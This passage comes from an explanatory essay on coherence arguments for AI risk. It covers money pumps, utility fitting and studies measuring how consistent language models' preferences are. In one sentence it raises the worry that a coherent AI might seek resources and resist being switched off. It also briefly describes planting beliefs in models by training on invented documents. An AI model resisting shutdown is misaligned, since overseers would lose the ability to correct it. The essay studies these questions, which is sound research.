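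In one case a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall in the stock, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to either, although the first two add up to 0.7833. A bettor who stakes a third of a unit on each of the two separate events, and a third against the combined one, makes (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about 0.011 units, whatever the stock does. The average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.002 per unit staked for the most coherent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, to about 0.2 for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. Nobody placed any bets, so these figures measure incoherence, not losses.

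GPT-OSS-120B resembled the cycler more than the waverer. When Andrews and Sarkar asked it each question five times, it gave the same answer all five times to 95 percent of them, and averaging the answers made only a modest difference. But when they put all 14 questions about a stock into one prompt, the incoherence almost vanished. Goldstein predicts a similar effect for choices, since a model can keep its later answers consistent with earlier ones in the same conversation. He suggests that the coherent agent, if there is one, may belong to the conversation rather than the underlying model. A dealer could get around this by opening a new conversation for every offer, unless the model's operator kept a record shared across conversations.

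The size of the possible loss also depended on irrelevant context. In some cases, one added sentence raised GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence about tenfold. One of the worst such sentences was a user's remark that they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70 percent.

The problem extends to prices. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six language models how much a described person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels, and found large, persistent inconsistencies. Such inconsistencies could cost money. Suppose an AI assistant values hotel A at 200 dollars and hotel B at 150, but would pay 80 dollars to move from B to A. A dealer sells it B for 150, upgrades it to A for 80, and buys A back for 200. The assistant ends up with no room and has lost 30 dollars of its user's money.

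### The argument that capable agents will become coherent

Steve Omohundro, an early writer on AI risk, used taxi rides to illustrate the money pump. As Arbital's *Coherence theorems* retells it, someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland will waste a lot of money on taxis.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* extends the idea from cycles to rates of exchange. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades all 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, and then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 fewer apples than she started with, because she gave 4 apples for each orange and got back only 2 for one and 3 for the other. However much she values oranges, she would have done better not to trade.

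Her trades are a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy does better in some way she cares about and no worse in any other. Yudkowsky argues that an agent has to trade at consistent rates to avoid such strategies. His other example is a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible. If he spends $1,000,000 on a transplant that saves one life but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that saves three, he could save more people with the same money. An administrator who makes every such improvement will act as though he put a single price on a life, except for some purchases too large to fit the budget. A similar argument about gambles leads to probabilities and expected utility.

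Applied to AI, the argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. An agent that can't be described as maximizing expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently capable agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently capable agents will act as if they maximize expected utility.

Many people who accept the conclusion find it worrying, because such an agent might seek resources and resist being switched off, whatever its final goal.

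The conclusion is only about behaviour. Yudkowsky says the administrator need not have any price in his head and may simply rearrange his spending until he can't see how to save more lives. If this argument is sound, a capable AI would become coherent with or without a separate valuation system, which contradicts step 5 of the argument from patients.

Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computing. But he argues that if an AI's remaining mistakes are too subtle for people to detect, we may as well treat it as coherent. That is reasonable for predicting what the AI will do in most situations, but another AI might still detect the mistakes and exploit them.

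### Objections to the argument

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues against premise 1, which its supporters often present as a theorem. The best-known candidate is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent's preferences over gambles fit expected utility if and only if they are complete and transitive and meet two further conditions. This theorem does not involve losses. The Dutch book theorem does, but it restricts an agent's beliefs rather than its preferences. Money-pump arguments connect preferences with losses, but only by making assumptions about how the agent plans.

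Thornley's main example is incomplete preferences. Suppose a musician has a job with an orchestra (A) and can't rank it against a teaching job (B). A slightly higher salary in either job wouldn't decide the choice, so the musician isn't indifferent between them. The musician moves from A to B, and then from B to A−, the orchestra job at slightly lower pay. Neither move goes against the musician's preferences, but together they leave the musician in the original job with a lower salary.

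The musician can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option already turned down. After giving up A, the musician refuses A−. The cycler's rule meant refusing a print the cycler liked better, but the musician can refuse A− without acting against a preference, because the musician has no preference between B and A−. An agent that knows its options in advance and has transitive preferences can always follow this policy without acting against those preferences. It will then avoid dominated strategies even though no utility function represents its preferences.

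Gustafsson would object that the policy makes the musician's choice depend on the past. He holds that if B and A− are the only jobs still open, it is irrelevant that the musician once had A. But premise 2 is a prediction about which agents people will build or which will succeed, and an agent with this policy keeps its money whether or not philosophers consider it rational. Completeness also matters for the rest of the argument, because Gustafsson's money pumps for the other conditions depend on it.

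The policy does make the musician behave more and more like someone with a complete ranking. After leaving A for B, the musician treats A− as though it ranked below B. But a musician who had started in the teaching job and never held A might well accept A−. No single ranking of the jobs describes both musicians, so an observer would also need to know their histories.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects instead that almost nothing about an agent's behaviour follows from the conclusion, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function. In Grace's account of his argument, a creature that twitches on the ground maximizes the function that gives 1 to whatever it does in each situation and 0 to everything else. An agent that consistently trades in a cycle might likewise value swapping itself. So an agent can be described as an expected utility maximizer without pursuing goals in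 any ordinary sense, let alone dangerous ones. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this logic but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

Grace tries to supply such a connection. She agrees that coherence rules out no behaviour, but argues that it can still make some behaviour more likely. She judges an agent's actions against the preferences it actually has, rather than preferences an observer could invent to fit them. In her example, two couples are sitting in parked cars. The first couple is happy to sit there, while the second is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple has a reason to change what they are doing.

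Her example from AI is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for 5 dollars a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for 7 dollars, then takes a 1-dollar discount for going only in the evenings. The user ends up paying 6 dollars a week for a worse membership than the original 5-dollar one. This exact sequence might have been the assistant's goal. But if its goals are to get a good membership and to save money, it has a reason to correct itself.

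This reply works only if the agent has preferences apart from its behaviour. Grace accepts that coherence arguments may not apply to an agent with nothing but habits. She also doesn't claim that the pressure toward coherence is strong, and notes that it hasn't made people coherent in hundreds of thousands of years.

There are three ways in which she thinks the pressure could act. An agent could reform itself, its makers could make it more coherent, or coherent agents could outcompete incoherent ones. For self-reform, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which Grace is the main author, lists roughly four conditions:

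- The agent can detect the incoherence.
- The likely loss is large enough to be worth the trouble.
- The prospect of loss motivates the agent to become coherent. (It might instead decide that losing the money was fine, since each swap was an improvement.)
- The agent can change its own preferences.

### What the patients add about self-repair

If intelligence were enough for an agent to notice and repair its inconsistencies, as in the first of Grace's routes, people who reason well after VMF damage should learn to choose as steadily as anyone else. Yu and colleagues found that VMF patients' choices were still more variable than those of healthy people, even though half of the people with frontal damage in the study had been injured more than ten years earlier and so had had plenty of time to learn.

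This is some evidence against automatic self-repair, but it combines results from different groups. Yu and colleagues don't report reasoning scores for their patients, so the evidence that such people reason well comes mainly from EVR and the 2012 experiment. The VMF patients in that experiment had weaker working memory than healthy people, and noticing a contradiction between two choices requires working memory. We also don't know how variable each patient's choices were soon after the injury, so a good deal of repair may have happened before the test.

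The patients also had only a little more inconsistency to repair than healthy people did. Healthy people chose inconsistently about 6 percent of the time and patients about 10 percent. If we treat these rates as the chance of picking the less preferred item at each offer, the formula for two prints implies that healthy people would pay about 11 fees in 100 offers and patients about 18. This is only a rough illustration, because the rates come from choices among ten or eleven items. It still suggests that healthy people are a better counterexample than the patients to the idea that people repair their own inconsistencies, because they choose inconsistently despite intact brains and a lifetime of practice.

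Neither group had much reason to make its choices more consistent. Participants paid no fee for switching from one Monet to another during the experiment, so the second of AI Impacts' conditions, a loss worth preventing, was missing. The first, noticing the inconsistency, may also have been missing, because each choice can seem right until it is compared with earlier ones. Yu and colleagues don't report whether the patients noticed that their answers changed. If they didn't, their failure to correct the inconsistency would show only that people don't fix problems they are unaware of.

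A fairer test would be to run a money pump on patients, which nobody has reported doing. EVR's lost savings don't count, because he didn't lose them by paying for swaps that brought him back to where he started. A researcher could give each participant a print and some money, then offer to swap the print for another for a small fee. Participants with stable cyclic preferences would accept swaps in one direction around the cycle and refuse them in the other, whereas those whose preferences wavered would accept some in both. Anyone who noticed they were paying to get the same print back would stop trading. If patients kept paying after healthy people had stopped, even when they could see a list of their past swaps, that would be much stronger evidence that reasoning doesn't repair unstable preferences.

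The Iowa gambling task doesn't show that inconsistent choosers can be exploited. Patients with VMF damage kept choosing the losing decks, and the review *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* reports that they did so even in a version in which the penalty came immediately and the reward later. But a person who keeps choosing the same bad deck is choosing consistently. The patients lost money because they failed to learn which decks were good or to act on what they had learned, and someone with stable preferences can have either problem.

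Memory of past choices is a more likely weak point. If the VMF normally helps people repeat earlier decisions, as Yu and colleagues suggest it might, damage would weaken the tendency that protects a waverer from the dealer. Ignoring the past may have helped MJ, the successful gambler whom Manohar and colleagues studied, because the odds in his task kept changing, but it would cost him money against a dealer with the same three prints.

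Even if patients clearly failed to correct their inconsistent preferences, we could infer little about AI, because people can't rewrite their own valuation systems. A patient who fully understood the problem could write down past choices or adopt a rule, but could not restore the damaged tissue. An AI might be able to edit its own code or training data, or ask its developers to retrain it. It could also keep an exact record of every trade, which would protect it from exploitation without changing its preferences.

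Developers could also train a model to be more consistent without waiting for it to recognize its inconsistency or try to fix it. Andrews proposes giving a model large numbers of invented choices and penalizing inconsistent answers. For purchases, the penalty would be the amount by which Afriat's efficiency index falls short of 1, which is 1 − 0.875 = 0.125 for the inconsistent fruit buyer in the first section. For forecasts, it would be the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the model. Andrews stresses that a model trained this way could still have terrible goals, since the penalty is zero for any consistent set of preferences.

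## Whether coherence grows with capability in AI models

If the prospect of losses pushes capable agents towards coherence, more capable AI models should make more coherent choices. Under step 5 of the argument from patients, however, a model could become very capable while its preferences stay incoherent. Researchers can test this by giving the same choices to weak and strong language models. The best-known study of this kind found that coherence rises with capability, but later work has complicated that result.

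### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models. They estimated a utility function for each model from some of its choices, then checked how well the function predicted other choices. This procedure is called a utility fit.

The researchers started with 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Each prompt labels two outcomes A and B, and the model must choose one by answering with its letter. The researchers asked each question ten times in each order and used each outcome's share of the 20 answers as the model's probability of preferring it. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so they asked about only 8,965, favouring pairs that seemed close in value.

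They then gave every outcome two numbers, a mean μ and a variance σ². In this statistical model, known as a Thurstonian model, an outcome's value varies around its mean from one choice to the next, and the agent picks whichever outcome has the higher value at that moment. (It is therefore a kind of mixture model.) The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

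where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose a kayak has a mean of 1, a coffee mug has a mean of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The fraction is then 1, and the agent picks the kayak 84 percent of the time. If each variance is 2, the fraction drops to 0.5 and the rate to 69 percent. A computer adjusts all 1,000 numbers until the formula matches the observed choices as closely as possible.

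The last step is to predict the model's choices for pairs left out of the fitting. For each pair, the prediction is that the model chose the outcome with the higher mean more often. If the model's choices don't follow a ranking, the fitted numbers will predict its choices in new pairs poorly.

| | GPT-4o | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out choices predicted correctly | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Average share of answers for the favoured outcome | 90.3% | 58.7% |

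(Random answers give 58.7 percent in the second row, not 50, because 20 coin tosses seldom split evenly.)

The predictions were more accurate for models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.756, so MMLU scores account for a little over half of the variation in accuracy. Choice cycles also became rarer, and Mazeika and colleagues put the probability of a cycle below 1 percent in the largest models. They give GPT-4o's figure as a logarithm, −1.61, which would be about 2.5 percent if the base is ten. The more capable models also came closer to the stronger sense of coherence. They valued a gamble closer to the probability-weighted average of its prizes, and the gap between the two had a correlation of −0.874 with MMLU scores.

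Averaging over the two orders affects these results. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It did not do this when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the constant "A" as indifference, and they found that treating it as a 50–50 split improved the fit for a wide range of models. This is reasonable when two options are close in value, but averaging also removes from the data an inconsistency that a dealer could exploit by choosing which option to list first.

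### Improving one of the options

A utility function can fit a model's preferences over a fixed list of outcomes without predicting how the model would respond to new ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, therefore took outcomes from the earlier study and built a seven-step ladder around each, with the original outcome in the middle and gradually worse or better versions on either side. A ladder about a recession, for instance, would run from the most severe recession at step 1 to the mildest at step 7.

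Suppose a model prefers step 4 to some other statement B, and prefers step 5 to step 4. By transitivity, it should also prefer step 5 to B. If it picks B instead, its choices form a cycle.

The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, people reviewed them, and GPT-5.5 checked that the steps were in a clear order. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed. The researchers then compared every step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. Each pairing of a ladder with a statement gives a curve of seven win rates, for a total of 3,000 curves per model. A curve passes if the win rate never falls from one step to the next. The table shows the percentage of curves that passed for the six models tested with reasoning both off and on. With reasoning on, a model writes out its thoughts before it answers.

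| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

The average over all 16 combinations of model and setting was 59.5 percent. Misunderstanding the ladders doesn't explain the failures, because models picked the better of two steps on the same ladder about 97 percent of the time when they compared them directly.

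Coherence did not rise steadily with size. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, but the even smaller GPT-5.4 Nano scored lowest of the three without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much older and smaller model, scored 60.0 percent without reasoning, slightly more than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, may make the small model more coherent than the larger one. This is a conjecture, since they compared finished models and did not distil any. Three sizes from one family are enough to show that a larger model isn't always more coherent, but not that size makes no difference.

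The effect of reasoning matters more for step 3 of the argument, the claim that coherence is not a by-product of reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues came close to switching reasoning on and off in AI models, which nobody can do with a patient. All three GPT-5.4 models became more coherent with reasoning on, by 17 to 33 percentage points. Reasoning can therefore produce some coherence, at least in these models, though it made GLM-4.5 Hybrid less coherent.

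A high score on this test can also mean that a model barely responds to the ladder. If a model prefers B to every step, its curve is flat and passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average curves were notably flat. With reasoning on, only 58 percent of its individual curves showed a statistically significant upward trend, the lowest figure for any model. A model can coherently care more about B than about how bad a recession is, but it then has few opportunities to contradict itself. The table's ranking therefore partly reflects how often each model faced a close choice.

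### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They give a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. The share of the error due to variance (variance ÷ error) is called error-incoherence.

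Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always says 110 has a squared bias of 100 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that says 99 half the time and 101 the other half has no bias and a variance of 1, so its error-incoherence is 1, the maximum, even though its answers are much closer to correct.

The measure can therefore rise even when a model's squared bias and variance both fall. If squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, total error drops from 10 to 2, but the share due to variance rises from 20 to 50 percent.

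The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. In every case, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared the shorter and longer halves of the attempts at each question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were more incoherent.

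The results for model size were mixed. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), larger models made more consistent errors on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so their remaining error was more incoherent.

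Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, it will probably act inconsistently rather than pursue a stable goal. RobertM objects in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that this conclusion relies on the everyday meaning of "incoherent", which the experiments don't measure. A model with a tiny bias and a slightly larger variance would be very "incoherent" by the paper's definition, even though it would almost always do what it was aiming at. He adds that coherence stayed the same or improved with model size in most of the experiments, although the abstract emphasizes the exceptions.

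In the comments on *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, the researchers accepted part of this criticism. One conceded that the word "coherence" had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", and the revised blog post describes the relationship with intelligence as "inconsistent". Another reply defended the paper by saying that two of its three main comparisons show incoherence rising with intelligence. But one of these is the imitation task, and the other is a survey in which people ranked animals, organizations and AI models by how intelligent and coherent they seemed. The third comparison, which tests language models on real questions, is the most relevant, and its results were mixed.

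The finding about long reasoning is stronger, but it has another possible explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can support more of the possible answers to a question than a short one can. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whatever model was answering. Splitting the attempts by length doesn't rule this out.

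### How the three results fit together

| Measure | What it tests | Trend with capability or size |
|---|---|---|
| Utility fit | Whether one ranking predicts other choices from the same list | Improves |
| Ladder test | Whether improving an option ever makes the model less likely to choose it | No steady trend |
| Error-incoherence | Whether the model's mistakes differ from one attempt to the next | Falls on easy questions, level or rising on hard ones |

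A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. The steady cycler from the previous section always gives the same answers, but no ranking fits them. A model might also rank 500 outcomes sensibly and still misjudge small improvements to one of them.

The utility fit and the ladder test are more consistent than their percentages suggest. Suppose a utility function ranks the steps in the right order and predicts 92 percent of a model's choices, the figure for GPT-4o, and that the exceptions fall at random. Each ladder curve involves seven comparisons, so the chance that all seven match the prediction is 0.92 to the seventh power, or 56 percent. Some curves with an exception would also pass, so the model's score would be somewhat higher. The average in the ladder study was 59.5 percent. This is only a rough illustration, because real exceptions probably cluster where options are close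 in value, but one model could plausibly produce both results.

Error-incoherence is less relevant to step 5 because it requires a right answer, and a choice between a kayak and a horse has none. The measure resembles the preference variability that Yu and colleagues found in patients, but it applies to mistakes on tasks. A model could make erratic mistakes in chemistry and still have a stable ranking of outcomes.

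The utility fit is therefore the best evidence that coherence and capability rise together, but it measures only whether a model ranks outcomes consistently. Ford and colleagues concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarize the models' answers about prices.

### Capability and post-training

Even if coherence rises with capability, intelligence may not be the cause. In pre-training, the first of two main stages, a language model learns to predict text. *Position* (2025), a paper on how to test models' reasoning, calls the result a base model. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, partly by rewarding the kinds of answers that people prefer. This stage often uses a reward model, which gives each answer a single score, so the training itself might directly push the language model towards a single ranking.

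For most of their experiments, Mazeika and colleagues used only chat models, which have been through both pretraining and post-training. A newer and more capable model has often had better post-training as well, so a correlation across these models can't separate the effect of capability from that of post-training. Comparing models from one family, such as the seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, helps because their developer probably trained them in similar ways. But a larger model may also learn more from the same post-training.

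*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg et al., 2026) provides evidence that coherence can change while capability stays nearly the same. Nutter and colleagues studied a technique for planting beliefs in a model by training it on invented documents. Researchers usually train the finished assistant on these documents. Nutter and colleagues instead trained the base model on them, then added the resulting changes to the assistant, a method they call grafting.

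The strength of a model's preference between x and y is |2P − 1|, where P is the probability, estimated by a utility fit, that the model chooses x over y. A probability of 0.9 gives a strength of 0.8, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0. The table shows each model's average strength over all pairs, multiplied by 100, alongside its average score for knowledge, following instructions and using software tools.

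| Model | Version | Capability | Preference strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Original assistant | 80.7 | 65.3 |
| | Assistant trained on the documents | 75.1 | 33.4 |
| | Grafted | 77.6 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Original assistant | 78.6 | 84.8 |
| | Assistant trained on the documents | 72.7 | 41.6 |
| | Grafted | 72.8 | 73.3 |

The two altered versions of Llama were equally capable, but one had much stronger preferences than the other. This is closer to the dissociation that step 3 requires than anything in the patient studies, since the researchers started from the same model and measured both capability and preference strength. It doesn't show that the weaker preferences were circular, because the fitted strength drops if choices become more variable and also if they stop following a ranking. The early patient studies had the same ambiguity.

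Nutter and colleagues suspect that training the finished assistant interferes with "the post-training that gave the model its coherence". Grafting's advantage fits this explanation, but grafting also weakened preferences, so the planted documents may themselves have some weakening effect. Their results also give reason to doubt that preference strength simply grows with size. The unmodified DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters but scored 67.7, well below the much smaller Llama's 84.8.

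*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) tested six assistants with 2 to 12 billion parameters. When they answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the action implied by their stated beliefs, and larger models did hardly any better. After training on worked reasoning, three of the larger models misapplied the payoffs in fewer than 2 percent of cases similar to those in training. Larger models did do better when they reasoned before answering, so capability mattered as well as training.

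In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), researchers varied the political slant of the examples used in the first stage of post-training. Models trained on examples from only one side scored 0.00 or 0.98 on a scale of agreement with the Democratic position, and training on an even mixture gave a score of 0.51. Post-training can therefore determine which preferences a model has. A score near 0.5 could mean that the model wavers, in which case post-training may also determine how firm its preferences are, or that it firmly takes one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest.

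### Comparing base models with assistants

A better test would compare base models with assistants of equal capability. If both were equally coherent, and base models became more coherent as they became more capable, post-training could not explain the coherence. If only the assistants were coherent, general capability would not be enough to produce it.

Ajayi and colleagues tested one such pair. On the ladder test, the base version of GLM-4.5 passed on 10.1 percent of curves, compared with 79.5 percent for the assistant without reasoning. This gap may reflect scoring rather than post-training, because the researchers scored the two versions differently. For the assistant, they used its answers, always taking the most probable choice. Its win rates would then often be exactly 0 or 1, which makes flat stretches common, and flat stretches pass. For the base model, they used the probabilities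 it assigned to the answers. These almost never tie, so a drop from 0.412 to 0.411 would be enough to fail a curve, unless the researchers rounded the figures. The base model's curves were very close to steadily rising, scoring 0.964 on a measure where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.957 for the assistant.

Base models may also fail because they don't understand the task. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compared base models with assistants as judges of written work, but the base models could not do the task, so the paper does not treat the difference as an effect of post-training on preferences. A fair test of coherence would first check that both the base model and the assistant can answer easy factual comparisons in a forced-choice format. It would show both several worked examples of a forced choice and score both by the probabilities they assign to the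 options.

Researchers can find large base models and assistants of equal capability, at least in mathematics. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) found that the base version of Llama 3 70B solved 95.4 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 91.5 percent for the assistant version. But a problem counted as solved if at least one of 20 attempts was right. A base model could match an assistant on this score while being much less reliable on each attempt, so researchers should match the models on single attempts too.

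Even if a base model's preferences are coherent, intelligence might not be the cause. The text it learned from is full of human judgments about which things are better, and the model could be reproducing a ranking that most writers share. Mazeika and colleagues found that as models become more capable, their utilities become more similar to each other, and they suggest that this is because the models' pre-training data overlaps. To rule out imitation, researchers could invent goods that no text has ranked, describe what each one does, and test whether the model's choices among them still fit one ranking. If they did, and if the fit improved with capability in base models, that would be good evidence that general intelligence can produce coherence by itself.

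If only post-trained models passed, that would support step 3, because capability without the right training would have left preferences incoherent. Step 4 would still need a separate argument, because post-training can change weights throughout a network and could make choices consistent without creating a valuation system separable from the rest of the model.

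## What consistent answers from a language model do and do not show

When a patient chose A over B, B over C and C over A, Yu and colleagues had to find out whether the preferences were circular or only unstable. A language model that makes such choices might likewise have one ranking but apply it inconsistently, switch between several rankings, or have none. Most experiments on models attach no real consequences to the answers, so even perfectly consistent answers might not reflect preferences that affect what the model does.

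### One noisy ranking or several

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Each of four tasks had 50 items, and the models compared all 1,225 possible pairs. Two tasks called for judgments about which of two jokes was funnier and which of two people a runaway car should kill. The other two had right answers, because they were about which of two US cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The researchers asked each question repeatedly, in both orders and in four wordings, and labelled the options with random letters.

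They then checked the answers for strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks A over B 80 percent of the time and B over C 70 percent, this condition requires it to pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time. A rate of 60 percent would be a shortfall of 0.2. Chance produces some shortfalls, so the researchers simulated 1,000 sets of answers in which each choice rate depended only on how far apart the two items were in the model's overall ranking. The real shortfalls were significantly larger in nearly every case. This was also true within a single wording and a single order, so pooling different prompts does not explain the result. But some of the differences were tiny. On city populations, Qwen 3.6 35B's average shortfall exceeded the simulated one by only 0.0002.

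Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several rankings and uses one of them for each choice. They fitted a mixture model with up to five rankings, allowing for some randomness within each. They report an effective number of rankings, which is 1 if a single ranking accounts for every choice, 1.38 if two rankings split the choices 90–10, and 2 if they split them equally. The table gives this number for the moral task, along with the typical shortfall beyond what the simulations produced.

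| Who chose | Effective rankings | Excess shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 0.033 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 0.086 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 0.092 |
| People | 2.57 | – |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 0.039 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 0.086 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 0.026 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 0.078 |

Gemma 4's single ranking protects children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. A similar ranking accounts for 59 percent of the human choices, and one that protects doctors and executives accounts for another 26 percent. The human figure pools many people, so it mostly reflects disagreement between them, whereas each model's figure comes from one model. DeepSeek-R1's figure is 4.89, close to the maximum of 5, which means the fit spread its choices almost evenly across all five rankings. In the researchers' simulations, the method was less reliable with five rankings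 than with fewer, so this model may have no clear moral ranking.

When the researchers left out a fifth of the pairs at a time, the mixture predicted the answers as well as or better than single-ranking models in most cases, with the largest gains on moral choices and half-lives. But in the table, models with more effective rankings don't consistently have larger shortfalls. GPT-OSS 20B has nearly four effective rankings and the smallest shortfall, while Gemma 4 has one ranking and a larger shortfall. If having several rankings were the only cause of shortfalls, Gemma 4 should have no shortfall.

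### Unequal noise

One possible cause is that the values of some options vary more than those of others. Suppose a model has a single ranking of three jokes, with average values of 2, 1 and 0. The first joke depends on a pun that the model detects only some of the time, so its value has a standard deviation of 3. The other two have standard deviations of 0.1. If the values are normally distributed, as the utility fit in the previous section assumes, the choice rates are as follows.

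| Choice | Average gap ÷ combined noise | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| First over second | 1 ÷ 3.00 | 63% |
| Second over third | 1 ÷ 0.14 | almost 100% |
| First over third | 2 ÷ 3.00 | 75% |

Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last rate to be almost 100 percent, so the model fails this condition even though its average values have a single fixed order. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains that the condition holds when choice rates depend only on where the options lie on one scale. In this example, the rates also depend on how noisy each option is.

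The test by Chawla and colleagues supports the conclusion that no single ranking with equal noise on every option could explain the models' choices. It doesn't support their broader conclusion that no single ranking could explain them, however noisy it was. The utility fits by Mazeika and colleagues give each outcome its own variance, so the test doesn't rule them out.

Majority choices that form a cycle are better evidence against a single ranking. GPT-OSS 20B usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Independent, symmetric noise can't produce this pattern, even if it is unequal across options, because the option with the higher average still wins at least half the time. A mixture of rankings can produce it, as in the example of the adviser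 with three meeting places.

The violations also appeared when models compared city populations, so they are not specific to values. Four of the seven models had between 2.18 and 4.86 effective rankings of the cities. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but DeepSeek-R1's main ranking of the 50 cities put it 41st, and two of its other rankings, which together accounted for 41 percent of choices, put it 3rd. These conflicting rankings reflect uncertainty about Denver's size, not several legitimate views of it. A cycle in a model's moral choices might likewise reflect trouble with comparisons in general, which is why the patient studies included perceptual tasks.

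### Moral choices, one set at a time

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, applied a stricter test to five models. They represented each of seven moral principles, including fairness, loyalty and physical care, with a sentence about someone violating it, and had each model compare the violations in all 21 possible pairs. A model might have to say whether it is worse for a boy to throw rocks at cows or for a student to copy a classmate's answers. The researchers used sentences from an earlier study to make six versions of the set, from severe violations to mild ones. They presented each version's pairs in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models. They didn't need to repeat the questions, because they measured the probability that each model assigned to answering "1" or "2".

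| Condition | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| The more probable choices fit one ranking | 36 of 60 |
| Every choice agrees with one ranking with a probability of at least 90% | 8 of 60 |
| The probabilities fit some mixture of rankings | 13 of 60 |

GPT-5.2 did best, with ten of its 12 sets fitting one ranking, six of them at the 90 percent level.

The last row is compatible with Chawla and colleagues' finding that mixtures often predict choices well, because a mixture can predict better than a single ranking without being exactly right, and Wasson and colleagues required an essentially exact fit. Models with firm preferences can easily fail this test. A model that picks A over B and B over C with probability 0.99, and A over C with probability 0.97, follows the ranking ABC almost perfectly but exceeds the limit for a mixture by 0.01. Llama 4's answers to one set agreed with a single ranking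 at the 90 percent level but fit no mixture.

The patients' choice rates met the mixture conditions outright in 34 of 39 tests, compared with 13 of 60 for the models. The comparison favors the patients, though. They ranked five items, which form ten groups of three, while the models' seven principles form 35, and any one group can cause a failure. Yu and colleagues also pooled choices made with an item on the left and on the right, which can make inconsistent choices look consistent.

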